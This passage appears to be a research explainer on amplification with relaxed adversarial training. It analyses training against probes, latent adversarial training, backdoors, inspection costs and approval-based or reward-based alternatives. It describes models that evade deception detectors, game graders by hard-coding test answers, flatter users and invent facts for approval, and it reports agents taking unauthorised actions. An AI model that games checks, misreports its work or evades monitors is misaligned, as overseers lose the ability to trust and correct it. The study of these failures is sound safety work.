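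2. The model looks again at each suspicious claim and decides whether to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction dealt with the problem. The reward is this estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more reward.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing an answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrected errors themselves. The probes were therefore much more useful for monitoring the model during use than for changing what it wrote without them.

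Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had improved its score without becoming more accurate. It made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it wasn't avoiding them. In 1,000 blind comparisons, another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality seems to have held up. But Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes and counted the hallucinations in the final test, so any consistent errors it made would affect both the probes and the test results. The researchers partly addressed this by checking many of its judgments by hand.

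Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of evasion to the reward probes reading a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes whatever text the trained model writes, so training can change the copy's internal activity only by changing that text. In this case, learning to correct mistakes was apparently easier than learning to write text that misled the probes. The researchers acknowledge that this could change with more training.

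A frozen copy has a serious disadvantage for detecting deception because its activity shows how an answer looks to the original model, not how the trained model arrived at it. If M gives a harmless answer as part of a plan to misbehave later, the copy processes only that answer. Cundy and Gleave's detector has the same limitation because it also reads the original model. A detector that reads a frozen copy is harder to evade, but it can't inspect M's own reasoning, which is the overseer's main job in relaxed adversarial training.

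### Probes refitted as the model changes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) ran a closer test of Hubinger's idea, using probes that read the model in training. It compared fixed probes with probes refitted after every training step.

For harmful behaviour, they started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse them, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. For dishonesty, they used Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model. At each step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored its internal activity for every word or part of a word, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. The loss had two parts:

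total loss = probe loss + β · drift

The drift term measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour on ordinary requests. The training loss has the same form as Hubinger's, with the drift term replacing the imitation loss. A probe score *z* above zero counts as harmful or dishonest, and the probe loss is 1 + *z*, or zero if that is negative. A score of 0.5 therefore gives a probe loss of 1.5, and a score of −1 or lower gives a probe loss of zero.

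With fixed probes, training reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models remained harmful. Their harmfulness score, which measures from 0 to 1 how usefully an answer fulfils a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The objection to putting a detector's verdict in the loss was therefore correct for these probes.

The result changed when the researchers refitted the probes after each adjustment to the model, using the same labelled examples but the model's current internal activity. Harmfulness then fell substantially, while scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions stayed close to their original level. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one simple probe and to 0.75 with several used together. By the end of the harmfulness runs, the refitted probes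 had rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions, compared with 35 degrees under ordinary training, although the two studies used different models.

The models' answers became less harmful, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of them. The models often treated a harmful request as something harmless or wrote text that made little sense. For example, Llama answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe can indicate what to avoid without indicating what a good answer would be. In amplification, the imitation loss would provide that guidance. The honesty experiment didn't have this problem, and Qwen gave coherent answers that challenged false claims in the questions.

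The faults also remained detectable after training against the probes. The researchers fitted new probes to the finished models and measured how often each scored a bad example higher than a good one. For harmfulness, the figure was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. A new probe could still separate harmful from harmless text even after a model had been trained against a fixed probe. An inspector who fits a new probe at each check might therefore notice evasion that the old probe misses.

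Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the fault, preferably ones that resemble the cases the inspector cares about. When the researchers fitted a probe to one set of lies and tried it on the pressure test, it scored only 0.73 on the original Qwen, and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. An overseer looking for deceptive alignment would have few, if any, real examples. The runs were also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, so the refitted probes might fail after much longer training.

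### What this means for the overseer's penalty

The experiments show fairly consistently that an accurate detector, a limit on drift from a model that already behaves well, and little opportunity for the model to learn which bad answers pass all favour honesty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a similar finding from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study of deception probes by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which the outcome also depended on the detector and the details of training.

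Imitative amplification does well on the last condition for its answers, because M learns from answers people wrote with the target model's help, which is closer to DPO than to GRPO. The penalty is different because it applies to M itself and gives gradient descent feedback at every step, as in the Zurich and Tübingen experiment, where fixed probes failed.

The overseer can respond to changes in M during a training round, even though the target model inside the overseer is fixed, because a person using the target model can study M afresh and notice that its internal workings have changed. The danger is that M learns to evade the network that predicts the overseer's estimates, which can happen if that network stays fixed while M changes. The developers would need to keep collecting new judgments from the overseer and updating the network with them. They could also hold back some judgments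 from the network's training and compare them with its predictions. If the predicted risk keeps falling but the overseer's own estimate doesn't, M is evading the network.

This safeguard doesn't help when M has evaded the overseer too. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training for this reason. Their deceptive models had learned to stay just below the detector's threshold, but many of the models' lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. A developer who looks at the whole distribution of scores, not only at how many answers the detector flags, may therefore get some warning.

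### Latent adversarial training

None of these experiments includes the adversary from relaxed adversarial training. The closest method researchers have implemented is latent adversarial training, which alters the network's internal activations.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version in which the adversary tries to cause one particular kind of bad behaviour. Divide the network into a first part, f, which turns a request x into internal activity, and a second part, g, which turns that activity into an answer. The researchers have a harmful answer and a harmless answer to each request. The adversary adds a change δ to the internal activity, within a size limit, and chooses it to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

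choose δ to minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

Training then adjusts the model to give the harmless answer despite the change:

adjust the model to minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmless answer)

The adversary changed the activity at four layers spread through the network. The researchers also trained the model on ordinary requests to keep it useful.

Their main test was resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. These are the success rates against Llama 3 8B:

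| Type of attack | Original model | After refusal training | With latent adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for text that causes compliance | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Another AI model rewording the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The last column also includes a related method that alters the model's representation of the input text, so latent adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement. The improvement came with a small drop in the score on a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

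Christiano argued for relaxing the adversary's task partly because finding a real input can be much harder than finding the failure, and the method's results support this. On an older Llama model, another method that searched for real adversarial text used more than 700 times as many passes through the network but did no better on most measures.

Backdoors match the RSA-2048 example more closely, because the trainer may not be able to produce the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that latent adversarial training helped to remove backdoors when the trainer didn't know the trigger and had only a vague description of the bad behaviour. They suggest that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a developer wouldn't have even a vague description of a fault that nobody suspects. In their experiments, training against an adversary that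 targeted no particular behaviour worked about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

Unlike Hubinger's proposal, the method has no amplified overseer to study the model and judge whether it is safe. Instead, the researchers write down in advance which answers are good and bad. The adversary also doesn't describe a situation whose likelihood could be estimated and used to weight the penalty. Some of the training may therefore target internal states that no real input would produce. An overseer could still use the method to look for bad behaviour that appears under a small internal change, and then investigate what might cause that change when the model is in use.

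### A detector that grows with the model

Amplification is supposed to make the overseer more capable in each round, but none of these experiments tests that. Refitting a probe keeps it up to date, but the new probe has the same limited form and learns from the same labelled examples, so it doesn't learn to recognise a fault missing from those examples. An overseer with a better model to consult might learn to recognise such a fault.

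One reader of Hubinger's work suggested that an overseer trained specifically to detect deception could become very good at it, much as the two networks in a generative adversarial network improve by training against each other. Hubinger thought it would be too late once a fully deceptive model was trying to fool its overseer, so the penalty had to prevent deception. The experiments don't settle this either, because they began with models that already had the unwanted behaviour or could easily learn it. To test Hubinger's claim, researchers would need to start with a model that doesn't have the behaviour, train it on a task that tends to produce the behaviour, and see whether a penalty prevents it.

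A fuller test would run for several rounds. In each round, a person helped by the last approved model would judge the new model, and those judgments would be part of the new model's training loss. Other researchers would know which fault the task encourages and would measure it separately. They could then compare an overseer that gets stronger each round with one that stays the same. If evasion became less common only with the improving overseer, this would be direct evidence for combining inspection with amplification. If evasion became more common with both, the model would be gaining more from each round than its overseer.

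### Whether to train on interpretability signals at all

Some people in AI safety think developers should not use interpretability tools in training at all, because they worry that models will learn to evade them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on these tools "the most forbidden technique" in a 2025 essay. Developers can usually replace a failed training method, but a monitor that wrongly indicates that a model is safe may lead them to release a dangerous one.

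Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defended this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), after critics objected to Goodfire's investment in it. He called it a fairly normal area of research that he, FAR.AI and researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had all worked on. He didn't know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but he thought they could be very helpful for safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out.

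The experiments are stronger evidence against an absolute ban on training against a detector than they are for using the technique. In some cases, the detector made the model more honest, and in the Zurich and Tübingen study, new probes still worked after training. This weakens the claim that training against one tool necessarily ruins the others, although the researchers tested only other probes of a similar kind. But small choices, such as the limit on false alarms, could turn an honest result into a deceptive one. A developer could easily make the wrong choice without noticing, because the detector used in training would indicate success either way.

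In 2025, Cundy and Gleave wrote that these concerns typically kept developers from using lie detectors in training. They expected this to change as deception became harder for human labellers to spot, because detectors reduce the number of expensive labels needed. They also doubted that a strong limit on drift would be practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models were using increasingly weak limits. Developers could therefore start training with detectors to save money, under conditions that favour evasion.

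Nanda thought early use in the most advanced models was unlikely for a more practical reason. Developers have heavily optimised their training software, and he expected that changing it to use a model's internals would be too much trouble without a major gain. One reader asked whether a developer could just add the method in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its initial text. Prasad and colleagues did roughly this with Gemma, although a 12-billion-parameter model is much easier to experiment with than the systems Nanda had in mind. Adding the method in post-training would not be enough for relaxed adversarial training, which needs the penalty throughout training.

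## What the inspection costs in training

A developer has to change the training software only once. Training competitiveness depends more on the resources used throughout the run. Imitative amplification with inspection uses these resources in three ways: learning by imitation, running the inspections, and redoing work after a failed check.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation has an initial advantage because copying an assisted person's written answers is a language modelling problem. When researchers find a better network design or a more efficient way to train language models, a developer using amplification can adopt it directly.

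Hubinger thought the amount of training needed would depend on whether imitation gives a model enough information to learn from relatively few examples. He expected imitative amplification to be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. A person can explain in writing why one transit plan is better than another, but can't easily write down how hard to grip a glass. On this view, imitative amplification is competitive to train if the main economic uses of advanced AI are cognitive.

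One complaint about imitation is that it treats every training answer as equally important. Developers can avoid this by choosing the questions M can learn most from, or by weighting some answers more heavily in the loss. Neither method changes the result of perfect training, because a perfect imitator still has the lowest possible loss.

Writing the answers takes human time. The 2018 experiments needed up to 24,000 answers for a single toy task. At an hour per answer, a trained person would need about 12 working years to write that many. A large developer could pay for that work, but realistic tasks may need many more answers, and people have to write new ones in each round.

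The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. In 2020, Hubinger expected this to cost much more than language modelling in complex environments, because the model has to generate its own data and learns little from each attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for the difference in computing:

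equivalent tokens of ordinary training = 5/3 · N · r · L

Here N is the number of questions, r is the number of attempts at each, and L is the length of an attempt in tokens (words or parts of words). With six attempts per question, as in that study, reinforcement learning on one question takes ten times as much compute as training on a single written answer of the same length.

Reinforcement learning also uses hardware less efficiently. To estimate developers' spending, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumed that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in ordinary training on text. At the middle of each range, chips run half as fast in reinforcement learning, which doubles the difference, so the question would take about 20 times as much chip time.

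The gap was even larger in a small experiment in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Training an agent by reinforcement learning took about 55 hours on one GPU, while training it to imitate 200 expert attempts took about 12 minutes. But the 12 minutes don't include producing the expert attempts, which is a large part of the total work in amplification.

### What reinforcement learning adds

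Hubinger pointed out that the comparison of training costs would be irrelevant if powerful AI turned out to need reinforcement learning. The leading developers of 2026 do use reinforcement learning, usually after a long stage of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes this order for a coding model from the software company Cursor. Cursor first trained an existing model further on text, mostly code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. Better prediction in the first stage led to better results from reinforcement learning.

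SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model. If so, 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training, much of it reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models couldn't, no matter how much computing they used to answer, but it thinks there is little data on how these gains grow with spending.

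This weakens the claim that imitation alone would suffice. Hubinger put the dividing line between cognitive work and motor control, but Cursor uses reinforcement learning for software engineering, which is highly cognitive. A developer that relied on imitating people would need amplification to supply the abilities its rivals get from reinforcement learning. In Shi and colleagues' study, assisted people did slightly better than the model, which is weak evidence that amplification can supply them.

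However, imitation still takes more compute than reinforcement learning in some settings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but its best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls as the compute budget grows. Neither result comes from a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

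*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large Chinese language model, learned by imitating more than ten specialist models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning for subjects such as mathematics and coding. It was trained to match the specialists' predictions on text it had written itself. This replaced a reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. Hubinger had suggested that a model might acquire an agent's abilities by imitating it, and here that worked with other AI models as the agents. The result supports imitation as a way to copy and combine skills, but the specialists first acquired those skills through reinforcement learning.

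### What the inspections cost

To compare the two kinds of inspection, suppose a run of plain imitation takes 100,000 updates, where an update is one adjustment of M's parameters. We can then measure how much each inspection adds to training, in updates. All figures here are invented for illustration.

| Type of inspection | Cost of each | Number | Added to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough inspection after every 1,000 updates | 1,000 updates | 100 | 100% |
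| Verdict in the loss at every update | 10 updates | 100,000 | 1,000% |
| Verdict in the loss at one update in 100 | 10 updates | 1,000 | 10% |

Hubinger expected relaxed adversarial training to need significantly more oversight in total than intermittent oversight. In this example, whether it does depends on how often the overseer gives a verdict. Verdicts at one update in 100 require little oversight, but M then goes 99 updates without correction, which weakens the constant push away from deception.

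Human time limits how often M can be inspected even more than computing does. The human part of the audit by Treutlein and colleagues took two hours. If every inspection took that long, 100 inspections would take 200 hours, 1,000 would take 2,000 hours (about one working year), and inspecting M at every update would take about 100 working years. M would also change before each verdict arrived, unless training paused.

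This is why developers would rely on a network that predicts the verdicts, with people supplying only a sample of them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a cheaper arrangement for tasks that are hard to score, in which the model in training also judges the answers and its developers needed only a small set of human annotations. An overseer can't safely save money this way, because a deceptive M would be judging itself.

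OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that inspecting leading models adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

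Inspection takes fairly little compute because most of the activity gets only a lightweight check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector uses a tenth of the compute of an update and sends one case in 100 to an investigation that uses as much compute as ten updates. The average is 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.2 updates per case. OpenAI uses a similar idea in LASER, a method in which simple classifiers choose the data that more compute-intensive reasoning models will evaluate. The weakness is that a fault the detector misses never reaches an investigator.

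The 20% also covers much less than Hubinger asks of an overseer. It includes a search for dangerous actions, but no attempt to establish M's objectives or what M would do on an input nobody can produce. A tool that lists the concepts active in a network usually has to be trained, and developers may have to retrain it as M changes. OpenAI's percentage also applies to computing used to generate text. In imitation, M mostly learns from existing text, so the overseer would have to spend extra computing on having M generate more before there was any behaviour to watch.

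*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that testing a model on tasks with several turns uses about the same resources as 72 training steps. Regular testing of this kind adds 40% to 70% to the budget. These tests measure only how well the model does its job, so 1,000 updates for a thorough search for deception isn't obviously too high.

The compute used per update also matters. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) reports that one step of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3.2 occupied 512 AI chips for about 50 minutes, or about 427 chip-hours. A verdict given as much compute as ten such steps could use over 4,000 chip-hours, enough for a lot of automated investigation. For a small model, the compute from ten updates would allow very little investigation.

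Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, argues that researchers should separately report the compute used to generate attempts, update the model and evaluate the results, because a larger model leaves room for fewer attempts or updates. Comparing the two kinds of inspection would require the same breakdown, since a total wouldn't show whether the compute had gone to the overseer or to a larger M.

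### Repeating work after a failed check

If a segment of training passes its inspection with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent, the developers always make a first attempt, make a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The average number of attempts is:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

On average, the developers train and inspect each segment twice at a pass rate of 0.5 and ten times at 0.1. In the invented budget, there are 100 segments of 1,000 updates, and each inspection takes as much compute as 1,000 updates. The total is equivalent to 200,000 updates if every segment passes the first time, 400,000 at a pass rate of 0.5, and two million at 0.1.

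Failures probably won't be independent. Suppose that half the segments pass 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. The average pass rate is still 0.5, but the average number of attempts is about 5.6, because the difficult segments take 10 attempts each on average. If one segment can never pass, no number of attempts is enough. Hubinger gave this as a way for intermittent oversight to fail on training competitiveness. Imitation might not produce models transparent enough for the overseer to approve, in which case repeating the same training wouldn't help.

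Developers already handle some other failures with little overhead. During DeepSeek-V4's training, an automatic system watched for sudden jumps in the loss. After a jump, it rolled training back a short way and switched on a stabilising method that makes training about 20% slower, then returned to normal training after a while. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the total overhead was close to zero. This works because a jump in the loss is easy to see and its cause is recent. A deceptive model, however, might have a normal loss, and the change that made it deceptive could lie many updates back.

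Testing repairs on a smaller model could also save money. The proxy models in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* keep only some of the original's specialised parts, but preserve the main trends of its training. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the proxy used about 13 chip-hours per training step instead of 427. A developer could use such a model to look for the cause of a failed inspection before retraining the full one. But a fault that depends on the full model's abilities, as deception might, may not appear in the smaller model.

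Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates that most of a developer's R&D compute goes to work other than the final training run, so repeating that run would less than double the total. If the final run used 30% of the compute, for example, repeating it would add 30%.

The lost time is harder to make up, and buying more chips doesn't fully solve the problem. A developer can run many experiments at once, but each segment of imitative amplification has to start from a model that has already passed inspection, so the segments can't run in parallel.

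OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much delay a leading developer will accept. In July, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unauthorised actions. It built new monitoring and tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

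After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems. It restarted the large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and continue, at least when the danger is public and obvious. They are weaker evidence that a developer could do the same when its overseer reports a possible fault that nobody has seen in the model's behaviour. A developer two months ahead of its rivals would lose its lead after about four two-week pauses. With 100 inspections, a pass rate of 96% would cause that many pauses on average.

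### When training on the verdict saves money

Relaxed adversarial training uses resources to obtain verdicts in the hope of having to repeat training less often. Hubinger concluded that it would be more competitive than intermittent oversight only if it made the model significantly more likely to pass the check.

The invented budget shows how much more likely. Let *p* be a segment's chance of passing after plain imitation, and *q* its chance when the verdict is also in the loss. Assume that the developers do the thorough inspection at the end of the segment in both cases. The average cost of each approved segment is then:

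- 2,000/p updates under intermittent oversight.
- 2,100/q updates with a verdict at one update in 100.
- 12,000/q updates with a verdict at every update.

With occasional verdicts, relaxed adversarial training takes fewer resources if *q* is more than 1.05 times *p*, so raising the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.53 would be enough. With constant verdicts, *q* has to be more than six times *p*. That is possible if *p* is 0.1, since *q* then has to exceed 0.6. If *p* is above about 0.17, constant verdicts can't save resources even if every segment passes.

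The penalty could also slow learning. If M needed 20% more updates to imitate people equally well, the figure for training with occasional verdicts would rise to 2,320/*q*, and *q* would have to be at least 1.16 times *p*. Detailed feedback can also reduce the number of updates. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports that more detailed scoring criteria let a research agent learn in 140 steps instead of 1,900, for about $1,700 compared with over $30,000 for an earlier system. Similar savings are unlikely here, because the agent learned how to do its task from those criteria, while M would mainly learn what to avoid from the overseer's verdicts.

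All this assumes that *q* is higher than *p*, which isn't certain. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes rewarding M for being as transparent as possible to the inspection tools, and perhaps building the network so that its knowledge and its objective are in separate parts. If this works, later inspections should also cost less, because the overseer would need less time to understand each model. If M only learns to get past the inspection, a final inspection with different tools could fail M more often than before, and one with the same tools would save money only by passing models that should have failed.

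OpenAI currently uses some verdicts in training but not others. It attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to changes in how it grades the model during reinforcement learning. But according to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it still aims not to grade the model's written reasoning, so that it can keep using that reasoning to monitor the model. Inspecting the reasoning therefore takes resources without directly training the model to pass the next inspection.

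Before a full run, a developer could estimate *p* and *q* by training several segments of a smaller model both ways, then inspecting all of them with tools not used in training. The two sets of models would also have to perform equally well, because a penalty that makes M less capable could raise the pass rate without making a competitive model easier to verify.

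## The same inspection with other training signals

A developer who wants abilities that imitation can't produce could keep the inspection and change what M learns from. Hubinger analyses four proposals that do this. One replaces imitation with the assisted human's approval, and another replaces it with a learned reward. The other two keep imitation and add reinforcement learning. The overseer is still a person with a model's help, but that model was trained differently, so it may be better or worse at inspection.

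### Approval instead of imitation

In approval-based amplification, M answers a question, and a person rates the answer with the target model's help. Training adjusts M to earn higher ratings. With the overseer's penalty included, the objective is:

total loss = λ · L_M − approval

Since a judgment of danger is itself a kind of approval, the overseer could also give one rating that covers both.

Perfect training on this objective generally doesn't produce HCH. M would maximise the approval of a person who consults an older model, that model would maximise the approval of a person who consults a still older one, and so on. To predict what this tree would do, we would have to know how the people would behave and how each model would maximise approval. Hubinger thinks this makes outer alignment quite difficult to guarantee, especially if the models learn to game the ratings.

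### One question under both signals

Suppose a city wants to know whether to build bus lanes or a tram line. In imitative amplification, a person asks the target model about costs and passenger numbers, then recommends bus lanes and notes that the passenger forecasts are uncertain. M's loss depends on how far its own answer is from this one. In approval-based amplification, the person reads M's answer, checks it with the target model's help and gives it a mark out of 10. Here is how three answers might do, with invented marks:

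| M's answer | Imitation loss | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bus lanes, with a note that the forecasts are uncertain | Low | 7 |
| Trams on a disused railway, which nobody had considered | High | 9 |
| Trams, supported by a confident forecast that M made up | High | 9.5 if the person believes it, 1 if not |

If the person catches the invented forecast with probability *c*, its average mark is 9.5 − 8.5*c*, which is higher than the cautious answer's 7 when *c* is below about 29%. The disused railway answer scores higher than the invention if *c* is above about 6%, but M has to generate it first. M could also learn which inventions the person can't check, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned which lies their detector missed. For those inventions, *c* would be close to zero, and the invention would score higher than both honest answers.

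Imitation gives M no credit for the invented forecast or the disused railway, because the person writes the training answer without seeing M's.

Gaming can also affect the person's check if they ask the target model whether the forecast is sound. Earlier training rewarded that model for winning approval, so it may have learned that people like to hear that their sources are reliable. A target model trained by imitation can also be wrong about the forecast, but training hasn't rewarded it for being persuasive.

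One version of approval would again have HCH as its limit. In this version, the person writes an answer before reading M's, then rates how close the two are. Hubinger doubted that this would prevent gaming, because a persuasive answer could still change how the person thinks about closeness.

### How approval changes the scores

Approval has an advantage in training competitiveness because people usually find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. A person could rate many answers in the time it takes to write one, and M can learn from ratings of answers the person would never have produced. But a powerful language model that measures how close M's answer is to the person's could also give detailed feedback. Gradient descent can use such a measure more directly than a human rating.

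If M is trained on approval, it could perform better or worse than HCH. It might find ideas that people recognise as good but wouldn't have had themselves, or ideas that sound good and turn out to be useless. Developers would notice the useless ideas that failed quickly. But a bad passenger forecast might take ten years to be proved wrong, and until then approval would look like the more capable method.

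As with imitation, the overseer can require M to be myopic when training on approval, because each rating covers a single answer. This is useful for inner alignment. However, M is learning to influence the kind of person who will inspect it. Hubinger thinks this could make M more likely to become deceptive, hide facts from the overseer, and obfuscate its internals if they affect the rating. Obfuscation would also make training more expensive, since M would pass fewer inspections. On the other hand, training M to give people helpful information could make it a better assistant to the overseer.

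Plenty of evidence shows that models find gaps in how people and programs grade them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests of their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. These are mostly failures of automated grading, so they are indirect evidence about a person's approval. Sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, is a closer match because it comes from training on people's ratings.

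### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a related method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A reward model learns from a user's feedback to predict how the user would judge an outcome, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to get high predicted rewards. When a task is too complex for the user to judge alone, agents from earlier rounds help the user judge it. Hubinger treats this as a form of amplification in which M maximises a reward learned from the feedback of Amp(M).

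The method assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because the user can't judge a one-word answer without working out the question themselves. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. This seems right for a mathematical proof, but for the tram line, a longer explanation also gives M more chances to persuade.

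The reward can depend on the result of many actions, and the agent has to work out which of them led to the result (the credit assignment problem). In approval-based amplification, the person has to solve this problem by judging how useful each answer will be later. Leaving it to the agent saves human effort and lets the agent learn long strategies that nobody could have rated step by step.

But it also gives M a reason to act now for the sake of later consequences, so the overseer may no longer be able to require myopia at each step. Hubinger's fallback is to require myopia for each episode, so that M may plan within a task but doesn't care what happens after it. He thinks this could be significantly harder to verify. The overseer couldn't treat planning ahead as a warning sign and would have to establish that M's plans stop at the end of the task.

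There are also two models to inspect, the reward model and the agent. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the inner alignment problem as covering both, and Hubinger's version applies the penalty to both. The limit resembles the tree for approval, with perfect reward modelling in place of approval. Hubinger calls the limit's alignment a very open question, because nobody knows what perfect reward modelling would produce, and the result might include malign optimisation.

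Recursive reward modelling needs people's feedback rather than the written answers that imitation needs, and it could find both new ideas and long-term strategies. But it could do worse than HCH. If the models in the tree have goals for what happens after their own tasks, those goals may favour different final answers, and the models may compete for control of the tree.

### Imitation with an added reward

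A developer could instead keep imitation and add a reward. In this hybrid, the assisted human acts in some environment, such as a simulation of a city's transport, and M earns a reward for how well the human does with its help. M still learns to imitate Amp(M), and the overseer's penalty still applies:

total loss = a · imitation loss − b · reward + λ · L_M

The limit depends on how the developers change the weights *a* and *b* during training. If they reduce *b* to zero, the limit is HCH. If they reduce *a* to zero, it is whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the environment. Hubinger expects that developers will usually want HCH because it is easier to understand. They could also let M maximise the reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH, but the measure of distance would matter a great deal, because changing one figure in a long transport plan might count as a tiny departure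 and still ruin the plan.

The two signals could complement each other in training. The reward gives M practice at long tasks, while imitation provides feedback even when rewards are rare. However, running the environment takes additional resources, and if HCH wouldn't show a skill that M learned from the reward, M will lose that skill as *b* approaches zero. The reward therefore needs to come from a task closely related to imitating HCH.

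M also has to present information so that a person can use it, which may make M more transparent. But a reward for changing what a person does could teach M to trick them, and a reward that spans many steps pushes M away from myopia. Reducing *b* to zero restores HCH as the result of perfect training, but it doesn't necessarily undo these effects. If M became deceptive while the reward was large, it could go on imitating HCH and keep its other goal.

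### Learning from an agent and then discarding it

The other hybrid trains two models. One is an agent, π, that learns by reinforcement learning. The other is M, which answers questions and is the only model the developers will deploy. Their objectives are:

loss for π = λ · L_π − reward

loss for M = imitation loss + prediction loss + λ · L_M

The prediction loss measures how badly a person with M's help predicts π's actions and the environment's responses. Lowering it requires M to output whatever the person needs to understand π and match its performance. At the end of training, the developers discard π.

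The limit is HCH if HCH could predict π and its environment perfectly, even if the developers keep the prediction loss. This hybrid can therefore match imitation's scores for outer alignment and performance. Its advantage for training is that π can learn with few restrictions. But the developers have to train two models, and π may be hard for M to explain. DeepSeek-V4 showed that one model can copy skills from others, but here M has to make those skills understandable to a person.

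Myopia is easier to verify here than in the hybrid with a direct reward, because a prediction is right or wrong when M makes it, and M is not rewarded for the prediction's later effects. It could still be difficult to train M to predict an agent that plans far ahead without M becoming such an agent itself.

Throwing π away also doesn't prevent it from causing harm during training. A deceptive π could choose its actions to influence what M learns, or break out of its environment. The overseer, Amp(M), therefore has to predict whether and when π will become dangerous. Training M to help people predict π should make the overseer better at this, but early in training, M may have learned little about π even though π is already capable.

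### An opponent as the inspector

In debate with transparency tools, the inspector is the model's opponent. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each debater can question earlier versions of the other and examine their internals, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deception.

The debaters would first have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that inspection can win debates. Learning to catch deception seems to require practising on deceptive models, which developers are trying to avoid creating. Developers could plant faults to provide some examples, but these may not resemble faults that arise naturally. The overseer also can't simply forbid deception, because one debater has to defend a position it doesn't believe.

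Nobody knows whether honesty wins under perfect play, the limit of debate training, since a false claim may sometimes be easier to defend than a true one. In theory, perfect debaters who can cross-examine each other could convince a judge of the right answer to a much wider range of problems than approval or reward modelling can handle. Hubinger points out that no real model is a perfect debater, so the practical difference might be very small.

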